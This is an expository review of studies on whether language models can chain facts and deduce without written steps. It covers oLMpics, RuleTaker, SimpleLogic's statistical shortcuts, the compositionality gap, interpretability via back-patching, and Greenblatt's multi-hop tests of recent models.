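By 2022, many more pre-trained models were available. Lialin and colleagues looked at 14 earlier studies of what language models had learned and found that nine covered only BERT, RoBERTa or both. They therefore ran the oLMpics suite on 29 models from eight families, with 66 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The families included GPT-style models, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), BART (which learns to restore damaged text) and UniLM (which combines several kinds of word prediction).

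The table shows zero-shot scores, in percent, on the two tasks that all the models failed. For model families with several sizes, it gives the range of scores.

| Models | Multi-Hop Composition | Always-Never |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.0 | 36.1 |
| BERT, base to large | 33.2–33.8 | 13.3–22.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 28.0 | 13.5 |
| DistilBERT | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| ALBERT, base to XXL | 14.0–34.0 | 15.0–37.9 |
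| BART-large | 33.8 | 14.3 |
| T5, small to XL | 33.8–37.8 | 10.7–34.3 |
| UniLM, base to large | 33.3–34.9 | 15.5–19.2 |
| GPT, base to XL | 32.6–34.0 | 9.0–31.3 |

The best score on Multi-Hop Composition was 37.8%, from a T5 model. That is less than four points above the majority baseline, and with 29 models tested on 500 items, it would not be surprising if one scored that high by chance. Many of the scores lie between 33% and 34%, which is also what a model would get by choosing the same position every time, and many of the models probably did something close to that.

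The lowest ALBERT score, 14%, is too far below chance to be due to luck. Something in the sentences must have led that model to wrong answers, though it isn't clear what.

The GPT models' scores need extra caution, because the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole sentences. In "the ___ is oldest", a left-to-right model has to assign a probability to "first", "second" or "third" before it reaches the word "oldest", when the text doesn't yet show whether the sentence is about the oldest person, the youngest or something else. The ages can still affect the sentence's total probability if the model gives "oldest" a higher probability after "the second is" than after "the first is". But that effect has to outweigh any general preference for "first" over "second". A left-to-right model that could identify the oldest person might therefore still fail this version of the test. Putting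 the question first and the position last would have been fairer.

### Size and training data

Lialin and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor the amount of text it was pre-trained on was a good predictor of its average score on the suite.

| Model | Parameters | Pre-training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-XXL | 235 million | 16 GB | 59.1% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 16 GB | 44.0% |
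| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 160 GB | 57.9% |
| BART-large | 406 million | 160 GB | 46.9% |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 750 GB | 59.1% |
| T5-XL, version 1.1 | 2.8 billion | 750 GB | 44.1% |

Random guessing on the six blank-filling tasks would average about 39%, and the weakest of these models score only slightly higher. ALBERT-XXL matched a model with twelve times as many parameters, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of size than it seems, because ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer and so does far more computation than its parameter count suggests.

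Lialin and colleagues suggest that small differences in optimisation or in how developers hide words may matter more than size or architecture. The two T5 models differ more than that. The original's pre-training included labelled examples of other tasks, while version 1.1 learned only from filling in blanks. The original scored 15 points higher, possibly because of the labelled examples, in which case its score doesn't show what word prediction alone can teach.

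All the models in this comparison are small by later standards, and the lack of a trend between 66 million and 2.8 billion parameters doesn't rule out one at larger sizes. Differences of a few points between models also mean little when adding a full stop can change a score by more than ten points. Lialin and colleagues give two different scores for BART-large on Age Comparison, 86.0% in one table and 49.4% in another.

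### Whether word prediction can teach composition

Lialin and colleagues inferred from the zero-shot failures that composition is "not learnable" with existing pre-training objectives. Their results give this some support. They tested models trained with five different objectives, including filling in blanks, predicting the next word and restoring damaged text, and none succeeded on Multi-Hop Composition. Allen-Zhu later found that models with up to 8 billion parameters mostly fail to chain two facts from the prompt, which is also consistent with the claim.

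But the conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. The experiments show that these particular models hadn't learned the skill, which could have several causes besides the objective.

The largest model in the rerun had 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on next-word prediction two years before the rerun, had about 60 times as many. Much larger models can combine some stored facts without writing out their steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of the two-hop questions in which the bridge entity was a country, but on only 7.6% overall. GPT-4o had also been through post-training, so this result doesn't prove that word prediction alone is enough for this.

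The wording may also explain the result. Multi-Hop Composition has one template, and the models had to handle it without any examples. They also had to answer in a single word. A left-to-right model would have an easier task if it could write "38 is the highest, and it comes second" before answering, but the rerun didn't let any model do this, so the result is at most about latent reasoning.

The inference also conflates the training objective with the training data. When Talmor and colleagues trained BERT-WWM on the Multi-Hop Composition items, its accuracy rose from 33% to 65%. They used the same kind of loss as in pre-training, with the choice limited to the candidates, so the main change was the text. This suggests that the model did poorly partly because predicting ordinary text rarely requires finding the oldest of three people and naming their position. If so, more text or different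 text might teach the skill without a new objective.

### Frozen and fully trained models

Lialin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the suite, and scores on Multi-Hop Composition rose to nearly 100%, compared with 65% for the best model in the original study. The scores most likely differ because Talmor and colleagues trained only the output layers on this task. Training those layers can't recover the three ages and their order if the frozen network hasn't carried them into the vector at the blank.

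Training the whole network removes this limit because the earlier layers can learn to compare the ages and send the result to the blank. This explanation is an inference, since Lialin and colleagues don't specify which weights they trained, but fine-tuning usually means adjusting all of them. They also don't say how many examples they used, and a larger number could also have contributed.

The two studies also measured different things. The results with frozen models show how much pre-training had already made easy to extract, which was very little. The high scores after fine-tuning show that networks of this kind can represent a solution and learn it from labelled examples. They don't show that the models learned it in pre-training, and they may not show that the models learned a general rule, since fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts. If the rerun kept the original split, the age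 ranges guard against one such shortcut, because memorising which training ages tend to be the oldest wouldn't help on the test.

Even when Talmor and colleagues trained the whole network, the models reached at most 53% on Encyclopedic Composition. The main difference between this task and Multi-Hop Composition is where the information is. In Multi-Hop Composition, all three ages are in the sentence, and the network only has to learn what to do with them. In Encyclopedic Composition, the model has to retrieve the name of a band from its weights and then use that name to retrieve a year. This suggests that chaining stored facts was harder for these models to learn, but the tasks also differ in their format and in how hard the wrong options are to rule out.

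### Newer models

The 2022 rerun appears to be the latest published run of the suite. oLMpics seems to have no scores for models released between 2023 and 2026, so its results can't directly show how much has changed since T5 and GPT-2.

Running oLMpics on a current model would also raise new problems. The items have been public for years, so the model's training text may have included them with their answers. For commercial models whose probabilities are not available, testers would have to ask for an answer and forbid written steps. Multi-Hop Composition would be the easiest task to update, since anyone can fill its template with new ages, change "oldest" to "youngest" in half of the items and lengthen the list until models start to fail.

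## Training models on rule-based deduction

The oLMpics tasks mostly measured what a model had already learned in pre-training. Other researchers tested whether a pre-trained model can learn to deduce by training on tens of thousands of practice problems. In each problem, the model reads facts and if-then rules written in plain sentences and has to work out what follows from them. Models soon scored close to 100%, and two years later Zhang and colleagues examined where such scores come from.

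### Facts and rules in plain sentences

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced RuleTaker, a test of rule-based deduction, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. One of its problems includes the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The model has to decide whether "Bob is green" is true. It is, because Bob is big, which makes him rough and therefore green.

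A program generates RuleTaker's problems. It draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random and applies the rules until nothing new follows (forward chaining). It then picks some of the conclusions as true statements. For false statements, it negates a conclusion or picks a statement that doesn't follow, since RuleTaker counts anything without a proof as false. True and false answers are equally common, so random guessing gets 50%.

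The proof depth of a true statement is the number of rules applied one after another in its shortest proof. "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the problem states it, "Bob is rough" has depth 1 and "Bob is green" has depth 2. If a rule has several conditions, the proof branches and only the longest branch counts, so a proof of depth 3 can use many more than three rules. For statements that don't follow, Clark and colleagues used the depth at which the attempted proof fails.

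They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times, each time with a different limit on the proof depth of the training problems. They then tested all five models on new problems with depths up to 5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Proof depth of test question | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
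| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The model trained to depth 3 was almost as accurate at depths 4 and 5, which it had not seen in training, as at shallower depths. The model trained to depth 0 scored near 10% on deep questions, far below chance, because it had learned to answer "false" to anything the problem didn't state, and the correct answer to most of those questions is "true".

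Clark and colleagues also deleted one sentence at a time from problems whose correct answer was "true". If the proof needs the deleted sentence, the answer should change to "false". The model's answer changed in 81% of these cases, and in the rest it still answered "true" even though the proof no longer worked. Deleting an irrelevant sentence almost never changed its answer.

Pre-training made the task easier to learn. When Clark and colleagues consistently replaced every word with a random one, which destroys the grammar but keeps the logic, RoBERTa reached 83.3% instead of 99.3%. ESIM, an older network without language-model pre-training, scored about the same on the original problems (84.2%). The model trained to depth 5 scored 66.6% on problems whose facts and rules crowd workers had rewritten in their own words, while a model also trained on rewritten problems scored 98.8%.

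### Leaving out a rule or a fact

RuleTaker gives the model everything it needs, while CLUTRR (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the rules. The model reads a short story about a family, such as one in which Brett is Frank's father, Frank has a brother called Boyd, and Boyd has a son called Jim. It has to work out that Brett is Jim's grandfather. The model is not told that a father's father is a grandfather, so it has to learn this from the training stories.

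Sinha and colleagues trained models on chains of two to three or two to four relations and tested them on chains of up to ten. Accuracy fell on longer chains. Even on chains of two and three relations, their best model built on BERT got 67% when the test stories used new wording and new combinations of relations. A graph network, which received the relations directly instead of the story, got 100%. The text models did almost as well when the test stories reused wording from training. Most of the difficulty therefore came from reading unfamiliar sentences, though the researchers also kept BERT's weights frozen, which limited what it could learn. Crowd workers with limited time scored 85% on two relations and 41% on six, while trained people with unlimited time got every story right.

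*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020), which shares its first author with oLMpics, trains models to combine a stated rule with a fact they must recall from pre-training. In one problem, the model has to judge whether a whale has a belly button when it is told that mammals have belly buttons but not that whales are mammals. After training on about 31,000 problems, RoBERTa-large scored 99.7% on new problems that stated both facts, 88.8% when it had to recall the category, and 65.2% when it saw only the claim it had to judge.

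The researchers also asked the model about the missing category facts directly. It scored 99.7% on problems where it had all of these facts right and 13.0% where it had them all wrong. The 13.0% score is good evidence that the model was combining the two facts, because valid deduction from a false belief usually gives a false conclusion. When the researchers added the facts that the model had wrong, its overall score rose from 88.8% to 98.3%.

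Leap-of-Thought is a much easier test than Encyclopedic Composition because models must recall only one fact, a common one about categories, instead of two.

### Two samples of the same problems

In all three tests, the same program generates the training and test problems, even when the test problems are longer. Zhang and colleagues examined what happens when the program changes but the logic stays the same.

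SimpleLogic problems are more uniform than RuleTaker's. Each is about a person called Alice and consists of facts such as "Alice is tender", rules such as "If tender, then homely" and a question such as whether Alice is dull. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, with at most four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. Proof depths range from 0 to 6. The sentences follow a fixed template and the adjectives' meanings don't matter, so a model can't fail because of unfamiliar wording or missing knowledge.

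Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would be a poor way to get training data, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead used two other methods:

- In Rule-Priority sampling, the program draws facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives follow from them.
- In Label-Priority sampling, the program first decides at random which adjectives will be true of Alice and then draws facts and rules that fit.

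Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but the two differ in how often they produce a given problem. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method, fine-tuned a BERT-base model on each set, and tested both models on both kinds of problem. The table shows accuracy in percent at each proof depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
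| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

The model trained on Label-Priority problems was nearly perfect on other problems of that kind, but its accuracy on Rule-Priority problems fell almost to chance after two steps. A model trained on both kinds was nearly perfect on both, but on a slightly modified version of Label-Priority that allows more alternative proofs, its accuracy fell to 65.8% at depth 4 and 55.2% at depth 6.

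Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. That may be slightly too strong for the model trained on Rule-Priority problems, which still got 99.3% of the depth-2 problems in the other sample right. It may have learned a sound procedure for short proofs and used a less reliable one for longer proofs. But a model that had learned the rules of deduction would score about the same on both samples at every depth.

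### A network that could solve every problem

BERT's size and design can't explain these failures, because the weights that Zhang and colleagues set by hand make it carry out forward chaining.

In their construction, the first layer turns each rule into a vector that holds up to three conditions and a conclusion, each with a truth value. Every later layer performs one step of deduction in two parts. First, the attention mechanism, which lets one position in a text draw on others, copies truth values from conclusions to matching conditions. If a rule has proved that Alice is homely, every condition "homely" becomes true. Because the copying is approximate, a true condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1 and a false one a value between 0 and 0.2. The second part of the layer then computes whether the rule's conclusion follows:

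conclusion = 10 × [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)]

Here a, b and c are the values of the three conditions, and ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If all three conditions are true, their values add up to at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any is false, they add up to at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra conditions that are always true.

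A BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem up to depth n − 2, because one layer reads the problem and another produces the answer. BERT-base has 12 layers, so it can solve problems up to depth 10. The researchers programmed weights that do this into a real BERT, and it solved every problem up to that depth.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

BERT could reach near-perfect scores without these weights because the answer to a logic problem correlates with simple properties of the problem, which Zhang and colleagues call statistical features. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can't make a provable conclusion unprovable, so a conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules.

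A small example shows how much this reveals. Suppose the only adjectives are "kind", "tall" and "shy", the only fact is that Alice is kind, and the question is whether she is shy. There are six possible rules with one condition, such as "If kind, then tall". Alice is shy if the problem includes "If kind, then shy", or both "If kind, then tall" and "If tall, then shy".

| Number of rules in the problem | Possible sets of rules | Sets that make Alice shy | Share |
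|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

A model could answer "true" whenever there are three or more rules and "false" otherwise. If each number of rules from one to five is equally common, it would be right 79% of the time without using the meaning of any rule. The answer was true in 49.9% of Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80.

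To check whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the Rule-Priority sample in which half the answers were true at each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the original model scored 95.5% on the ordinary sample and 88.3% on the balanced one, so the rule count, or something closely tied to it, must have been helping. A BERT trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

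That is still a poor score, which suggests that the model also relied on other features. One is the average number of conditions per rule, which is informative because a rule with more conditions is harder to trigger. Features also become more informative in combination. In the Rule-Priority sample, the answer is true for 90.8% of problems with 15 facts. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules of a certain average length, it is true for 99.1%. Balancing that single combination would require generating at least 55 times as many problems, so Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to remove all such features from the training data.

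The correlations also explain the failures of a model trained on one sample and tested on the other. The share of true answers rises with the number of rules in both samples, but along a different curve in each, so a model that has fitted one curve makes errors on the other.

### What a network can represent and what it learns

The hand-built network shows that weights that solve SimpleLogic exist, but not that training will find them. A network that combines many statistical features can have a training loss almost as low as one that deduces, so minimizing the loss does not strongly favour deduction.

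A test on problems from the same program can't distinguish the two networks either, because the features predict those answers just as well. This weakens the evidence from RuleTaker's 97.6% accuracy at depth 5, since the deeper problems came from the same program as the training problems. Clark and colleagues' deletion test is better evidence because it changes whether the conclusion follows while leaving nearly everything else in place, and the model was wrong a fifth of the time on it. On hand-written problems, their deepest-trained model scored over 90% on five of the six sets but 76.7% on the largest, where a model trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5%.

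A model that fails to learn deduction from one sample might still learn it with different training. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small Transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority problems and tested them on Label-Priority ones. To weaken the shortcuts, they added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

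The pairs alone didn't improve latent answers up to depth 6. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model relying entirely on shortcuts has nothing to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. Also training the same model to write out proofs raised its latent accuracy by about 19 points on average, and with that training the pairs added about 7 more. Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 then made latent answers as accurate as written-out ones on the new sample, up to the depth seen in training, but written-out answers remained better at greater depths.

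So networks can learn a procedure that carries over to another sample if the data, the training targets and the number of layers are right. But these networks weren't pre-trained language models, and their input included tags marking each word's role, such as fact or conclusion. They may still rely on more complicated features that the pairs didn't remove.

Another approach is to apply the same layer repeatedly, so that the number of steps can grow with the problem. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found that this let a small network find longer paths through a graph than those it had trained on, while ordinary Transformers found almost none of these longer paths. On chains of relations described in text, the repeated layer didn't beat ordinary Transformers but came within two points of them with far fewer parameters.

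### Current models at greater depth

RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, a similar test from 2023, stop at a depth of about five, which current models can handle without training on the task. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim therefore tested depths up to 22 in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026). They wrote the facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, to avoid the ambiguity of English. Half of the statements were provable, so random guessing would score about 50%. The eight models, released between February and April 2026, could write out their reasoning before answering.

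All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate until depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22.

These problems take more work than their depth suggests, because the proofs branch and every fact and rule is needed, though Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains. Deeper problems are also much longer. A typical problem has 95 rules and 268 facts at depth 10, and about 1,800 rules and 4,900 facts at depth 20. To separate the effects of depth and length, the researchers asked questions of different depths about the same programs, which were all about 2,600 tokens long. The table gives the average accuracy of four models with downloadable weights.

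| Proof depth | Original problems: median length in tokens | Original problems: accuracy | Fixed length: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Depth and length lowered accuracy by similar amounts. At depth 0, the model only has to check whether the program states a fact, and surrounding that fact with other material lowered accuracy by 14 points.

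As the problems got deeper, most of the models increasingly answered "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements. This tendency also makes some correct answers weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear. At the same depth, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable statements but named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

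Some failures may come from models stopping too early. Several models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens even on the deepest problems. At depth 20, that is about three tokens for each fact and rule, far too few to write out the proof. The 64,000-token output limit would also be tight. A standard Prolog program solves the largest problems in half a second.

CLUTRR is also still unsolved. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) collects published scores for systems that read the stories without hand-written rules. Llama-3-70B scored 56.3%, GPT-4o between 57.6% and 61.9%, and the best frontier reasoning model 73.2%. Reading still seems to be the main obstacle, as it was in 2019. Mohsenvand attached a small network for chaining relations to a 7-billion-parameter language model, which raised the language model's score from 33.3% to 64.6%. Given the relations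 directly instead of the text, the small network solved every story with five to ten relations.

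## Two-hop questions answered without written steps

RuleTaker and SimpleLogic supply every fact and rule that the model needs, but a question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires the model to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Current models rarely have trouble with this if they can write down "John Lennon" first. If they have to answer immediately, they often get such questions wrong even though they know both facts.

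### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both parts correctly when asked separately. If a model can answer both parts of 100 questions but gets only 60 of the combined questions right, the gap is 40%. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that they found a significant gap in several models.

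The measure leaves out questions with a part the model doesn't know, because they don't test whether it can combine facts. Suppose a model knows both parts of 100 out of 200 questions and combines 60% of them correctly, so its overall accuracy is 30%. A newer model knows both parts of 180 questions and also combines 60% correctly, so its accuracy is 54%. The gap is 40% for both models because the newer one is no better at combining facts.

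Some published figures look like compositionality gaps but use a different denominator. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models two documents, sometimes in different languages, that together contained the answer. They report "compositional failure" in up to 18% of cases, counted as a share of wrong answers. The first model above knew both parts in 40 of its 140 wrong answers, so their method would give 29% instead of 40%.

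Meng and colleagues also counted the opposite case, in which a model gets the whole question right but misses the part about the bridge entity. The compositionality gap excludes these questions. They made up 7% of the correct answers from Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, when the questions and documents were in English, and 33% when the question was in Chinese and the documents were in other languages. The bridging document still influenced these answers, so the model was using information that it couldn't report when asked directly.

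### Right answers without the two hops

A model can also get a two-hop question right by a shortcut, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Yoko Ono is a likely completion of almost any sentence about a musician's spouse, and her name often appears near the title "Imagine". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured how often such shortcuts work. They generated 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and also gave six models incomplete versions, such as "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". For 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model, at least one incomplete version was enough to produce the right answer, so they dropped these questions.

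The filter can't catch every question that a model answers without reasoning. A model may need the whole question but have seen a sentence in training that answers it.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Sohee Yang and colleagues, excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. One of its example questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to work out the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" must appear together in many documents, and the United States is also a good guess for any question about Olympic hosts. Yang and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or from part of the wording. For commercial models,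 they could only estimate which entities and answers appeared together, because the developers don't publish their training text.

On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, and about 5% of the time when it was a year. The compositionality gaps were therefore roughly 20% and 95%. An average over all question types depends mostly on how many of each type the testers included.

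The same models did far better when they could write a chain of thought, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures. Yang and colleagues also found traces of the bridge entity inside the networks more often for the types of question that the models answered well. They saw the ability emerge during pre-training, which is some evidence that word prediction can teach it, though it seems to do so for some kinds of fact and hardly at all for others.

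### Where the bridge entity appears

To answer the question about "Imagine" without written steps, a network must identify Lennon early enough that later layers can look up his wife. Biran and colleagues tested whether this happens in their six models, which have 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The second group contains the failures that the compositionality gap counts.

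The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity. They took one layer's vector at the word "Imagine" and pasted it into an unrelated prompt, a list of short descriptions of things like Syria and Samsung. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the vector already held the bridge entity. This worked for 41% to 78% of the questions, and the bridge entity almost always first appeared in the early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the question. In between, mostly in the middle layers, the last word drew on the vector at "Imagine". When the researchers blocked that connection, the model's answer often changed.

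This order of events suggests that the network could fail by identifying Lennon too late. If it stores the fact about his wife in, say, layers 8 to 12 but only identifies him in layer 14, it has already passed the layers it needs. To test this, the researchers used a method they call back-patching. They fed the vector from a late layer back into an earlier one and let the network continue from there, so it could use the layers it had already passed. The table shows the average layer at which they could first read the bridge entity, and the percentage of wrong answers that back-patching corrected.

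| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Corrected by patching at the end of the first hop | Corrected by patching at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
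| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The averages only partly support the idea that the bridge entity appears too late. In LLaMA 3 8B it appears three layers later when the model answers incorrectly, but in two of the other models it appears slightly earlier. It is also readable nearly as often when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so many failures must happen after the first hop.

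Back-patching is better evidence because it changes the computation and produces the right answer. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, though, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Some of those successes will be luck, especially where only a few answers are plausible. The researchers also had no way to tell in advance which pair would work, so they don't propose back-patching as a practical fix.

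### Facts the model has only just learned

Even a careful filter leaves some doubt about what a model has read, so Balesni and colleagues invented the facts. They made up 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Showing, the city where Hay was born. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on all the individual facts in 30 phrasings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The two-hop questions for the other 243 sets were used for testing.

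All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they scored at chance. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a city picked at random from the test set, so the probabilities didn't favor the right answer either.

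The late-bridge explanation predicts a better result than this. If the network stored facts in random layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the layers up to layer 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Rewarding the network for representing the bridge entity in the middle of the question didn't help either.

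Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions when the two facts appeared in the same training document, possibly because it learned a direct link from the first name to the city. It could also answer some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other sets of names.

The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, likes the programming language Scala best, then asked for the creator or release year of that person's favorite language. Nothing in pre-training could link the fictional person to the answer, so the model had to go through Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it probably combined the two facts in around 30% of the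 cases where it had both. This implies a compositionality gap of about 70%, but it also shows that the model can take two hops without writing out any steps.

It is still unclear why models fail to combine two new facts but succeed when only one of the facts is new. Models may represent facts from pre-training differently from facts learned in fine-tuning, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why models can combine one of each. To explain the failures, they suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a network to produce "Hay", and that the vector for producing a name may be unsuitable for looking up facts about that name.

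The last fact may explain the difference between the experiments. The fact about Scala's creator comes from pre-training, where it will have appeared in many contexts, while the fact about Hay's birthplace is new. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this reading. It found that small Transformers trained from scratch failed only when the fact needed for the second hop had never served as a second hop in training.

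Talmor and colleagues taught their models the individual facts shortly before testing the models on Encyclopedic Composition, an oLMpics task. If recently taught facts are unusually hard to combine, part of the models' failure on that task may come from how they learned the facts.

### Greenblatt's questions with two, three and four hops

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published a test for recent models that uses only real facts. The question about Tesla's age at death and the element radon is one of its two-hop items. Each item starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next hop uses that number to pick out something else, such as the state that joined the union in that position or the winner of a Nobel Prize in that year of the twentieth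 century. Further hops ask for the state's flower or motto, or the winner's birthday. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the Nth state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

The number in the middle makes shortcuts unlikely, because hardly any text mentions both Pushkin and the goldenrod. Greenblatt chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate answers. He also avoided trivial hops, such as from "the 17th US president" to Andrew Johnson, because the phrase is used for him so often that a model may treat it as a name.

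Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so a current model can recall nearly all the facts involved. It answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing. In the test without written reasoning, Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the model wrote anything before it.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The columns without filler are for the question alone. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their highest scores when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300.

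| Model | Two hops, without filler | Two hops, highest score | Three hops, without filler | Three hops, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 9.7 | – | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing on two-hop questions and no better than guessing on three-hop ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, got most of the two-hop questions right. These are accuracies, not compositionality gaps, and GPT-4 may have lacked some of the facts, though it is unlikely to have lacked 90% of them.

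No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions, a steeper drop than the earlier ones. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 60% chance of making each link between two facts, it would get 36% on three hops, close to its actual 34%, and about 22% on four. Something besides a steady accumulation of errors seems to cause the drop. A shortage of layers is an obvious candidate, though Greenblatt didn't test this.

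The Gemini figures need some caution because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. To prevent it, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, showed it 20 worked examples with immediate answers, and marked a reply as wrong if it came back with any reasoning. The service between Greenblatt and the model might still have hidden some reasoning, which would make the scores too high. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated them at a bit under 10%. Two results count against hidden reasoning. Raising the 20-token limit on replies made little difference, and Gemini failed on four-hop questions, which would be easy with hidden reasoning.

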